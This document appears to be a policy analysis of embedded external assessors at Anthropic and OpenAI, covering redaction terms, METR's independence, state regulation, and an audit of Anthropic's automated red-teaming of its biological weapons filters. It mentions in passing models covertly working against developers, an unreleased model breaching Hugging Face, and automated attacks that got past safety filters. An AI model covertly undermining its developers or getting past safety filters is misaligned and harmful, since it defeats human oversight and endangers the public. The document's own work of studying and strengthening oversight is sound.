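These choices can determine whether a review finds a problem and whether anyone fixes it. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on contractors' conversations. A reviewer who read the policy and interviewed managers could easily have missed this, especially if the managers hadn't noticed it either. A reviewer who sampled the filters' logs in June 2025 would have had a good chance of finding it ten months sooner. But the finding would have improved safety only if someone at Anthropic had to act on it.

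Anthropic's yearly compliance review is relatively limited in method because the reviewer looks only at procedure. The company also pays the reviewer, who may want to be hired again.

### Assessors inside the building

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, using some of the same tools and records as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that only the company's staff use. Other dangers depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which nobody can learn by testing a model.

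Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

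OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors with narrower assignments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
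| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible assessors, but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise. The nonprofit Transluce agrees about its own access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the pilot is not comparable to employee-like access.

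NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

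These limits would make it very hard to find out how a framework influenced a decision, though they might not matter much for testing a model. The best evidence of that influence is what people wrote to each other before the decision, much of which will be in Slack. An employee who thinks a manager ignored the framework is also unlikely to tell an assessor who must first inform the company.

None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. Amodei's September proposal, by contrast, gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. METR is therefore better placed at Anthropic than at OpenAI to apply the conformance and performance tests.

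Even the narrower assignments may not produce clear answers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### Who may redact what

Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

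Anthropic had much broader rights over METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which appeared three weeks after that announcement. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

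Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because evidence about what speeds up AI research could help rivals go faster, which could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also concealed much of the evidence about how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, just before its stock-market listing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made them for that reason, but readers can't check and have to rely on METR.

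OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. Under its terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

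Transluce has agreed not to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets its unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public. But it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A refusal can be informative, particularly if it concerns the evidence most relevant to a safety claim.

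OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because the public may need to know about it before the next release.

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish certain documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that does so must describe, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. An embedded assessor's contract should include a similar duty to keep the evidence, so that someone could later check whether the redactions were justified.

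### Is METR too close to the labs, and too small?

Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's risk assessments comes from METR, so METR's independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) unequivocally concludes that it is not a meaningful check.

Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges finds this badly misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

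Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which he values in the millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, also paid for a RAND programme through which METR received $10 million. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits he can't prove it.

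The third objection is METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study of research speed from August 12 to October 29. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

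METR had answered part of this before Gyges wrote, acknowledging in its report on four AI companies that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It had offered companies the option of leaving the project silently and challenged relatively few redactions. It had also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

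METR's record also suggests that it isn't lenient with Anthropic. In its May review of the company's case on automated research, METR criticised the staff survey central to the argument for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In the autumn, METR called another part of Anthropic's case "far from adequate" and suggested that the company had missed its own threshold.

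METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time. This doesn't show that METR was biased, since an honest reviewer would also have agreed if the risk was low. The admission about redactions is more worrying, because readers depend on METR to resist redactions they can't see.

METR is a check in the sense that it finds faults and publishes them, but it can't make the company stop. Because auditors work by sampling, half a year of one person's work can be enough to examine one claim closely, but it is nowhere near enough to oversee a whole company.

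METR also partners with AISI, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. These links make it less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but they also mean that governments looking for a second opinion may consult the same few people.

Evaluators' dependence on the company for money and access would be easier to fix than their friendships with its staff. A public body could pay the evaluators, and a law could give them a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence.

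### Public authorities

Governments have the authority that METR lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and fine the developer. In California, SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue over violations, but the law doesn't place inspectors inside the labs.

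The November Carnegie report, by Ziosi and colleagues, recommends that California strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate AI, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses choices the state has to make early, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

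The first request may be the hardest, because the state is competing with AI companies for the same experts. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves, all disclosed in the report, suggest that people able to judge a lab will often have worked for one or be about to. The moves don't show that the report is biased.

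Even a well-staffed authority enforcing SB 53 would mainly check conformance. To find out whether a framework reduces risk, someone would have to assess adherence, use and outcomes, and then ask whether the framework caused those outcomes.

### A worked assessment: Anthropic's red-teaming goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a convenient place to try this because its goals are public and most have dates. Anthropic hopes publishing them will act as a "forcing function" that gets many departments to cooperate on safety work. The goals aren't binding, but GovAI reports that the company has said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

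One goal was for Anthropic to develop an internal red-teaming method at least as good as its existing bug bounties, which paid outsiders to find ways past its filters.

#### Did Anthropic meet the goal as worded?

On February 19, Anthropic set a goal of developing a method for testing its chemical and biological weapons filters that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of all its bounty participants. A report would then evaluate whether the company's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet its deadline of January 1, 2027.

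It says it completed the goal on October 6, and it published a short summary on October 19. An automated system attacked three generations of filters on the same eight questions that bounty participants had worked on, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

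This is a strong result. If the two sides had been evenly matched, the system's chance of winning all 23 untied contests would be 0.5²³, or about one in eight million. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because a weakness in one generation of filters may persist in the next, so the contests aren't independent. But the system also came out ahead on all eight questions. Even if each question counts as a single contest, the chance of an evenly matched system doing that would be one in 256.

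Whether the result satisfies the goal's wording is less clear. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological filters. Comparing the system with the best submission on each question is a reasonable way to measure the participants' collective ability, but a large group may also find many different weaknesses. A system that found one serious weakness per question could beat the best submission every time and still miss most of the weaknesses the group found.

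Anthropic says it judged its findings to be more substantial in aggregate, which is the test it had set. It hasn't published the report behind that judgement, though it plans a longer blog post. For now, an auditor should record the biological part of the goal as met, based on the company's own evidence, and the chemical part as unverified.

#### Did the goal change decisions?

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's managers use the Roadmap as a whole. In May they moved a deadline for long-shot security research from May 15 to September 30, explaining that they wanted to spend the resources on another Roadmap goal, a broad improvement in security. They evidently weighed the two goals against each other.

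There is no comparable public evidence for the red-teaming goal. Anthropic finished almost three months early, which could mean that the goal motivated people to work faster or that the work was already well advanced. When Anthropic set the goal, it had a technical approach in mind that it thought should succeed if carried out well. An evaluator would need to know whether anyone gained staff or computing power because of the goal, and how those resources would otherwise have been used.

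The results should also have affected later decisions, such as which filters to repair first or whether to delay a release. Anthropic removed the completed goal from the Roadmap, and the October version has no new red-teaming goal.

#### Did misuse become harder?

The test measured how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, but finding them doesn't protect anyone until engineers fix them. Taken alone, the result is a little worrying. If an automated system can outdo the best bounty participants in a day or two, a well-funded attacker might be able to build a similar one.

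Anthropic probably has some of the evidence needed to answer this question. Because the system attacked three generations of filters on the same questions, the company could compare how long the system took to find weaknesses in each generation and how serious they were. If the newest filters took longer to break, the filters are probably improving. The published summary combines the results for all three generations, so readers can't make this comparison.

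A better test would run the system again with new questions after engineers had fixed the weaknesses it found. The filters might do well on the old questions only because of those particular fixes. Independent attackers should also test the filters, since a system can keep missing the same kind of flaw.

#### Does the goal deserve the credit?

Even if the filters did become harder to beat, Anthropic would have had reasons to automate its red-teaming without a public goal. Its models improved quickly during 2026, which probably made automation much easier, and a system that works in two days is attractive when a bounty takes months.

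In May, after finishing its report on data retention, Anthropic chose not to set a new public goal for that work because it thought other internal processes would keep it moving. Red-teaming might also have moved ahead without a public goal. The goal deserves little credit if the project already had staff and a schedule before February 19. But if the team was competing for resources and won them by pointing to the public deadline, the goal deserves credit for the months it saved and for any misuse the company prevented in that time.

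| Question | What is public | What would supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic meet the goal as worded? | Yes for biological filters, by its own account | The full evaluation report, including any chemical tests and a count of distinct weaknesses |
| Did the goal change decisions? | Only that managers traded off other Roadmap goals | Staffing and computing requests from before and after February 19 |
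| Did misuse become harder? | Nothing that settles it | Results for each generation of filters, repair records and a repeat test on new questions |
| Does the goal deserve the credit? | Anthropic had a technical approach in mind when it set the goal | The project's earlier plans and schedule, and messages arguing for its priority |

METR's team at Anthropic is probably the only outside group that could now ask for all of these documents. Details of the weaknesses should stay secret, but METR could publish the number found, the number that engineers had fixed, and when the project first got staff, without helping anyone get past the filters.
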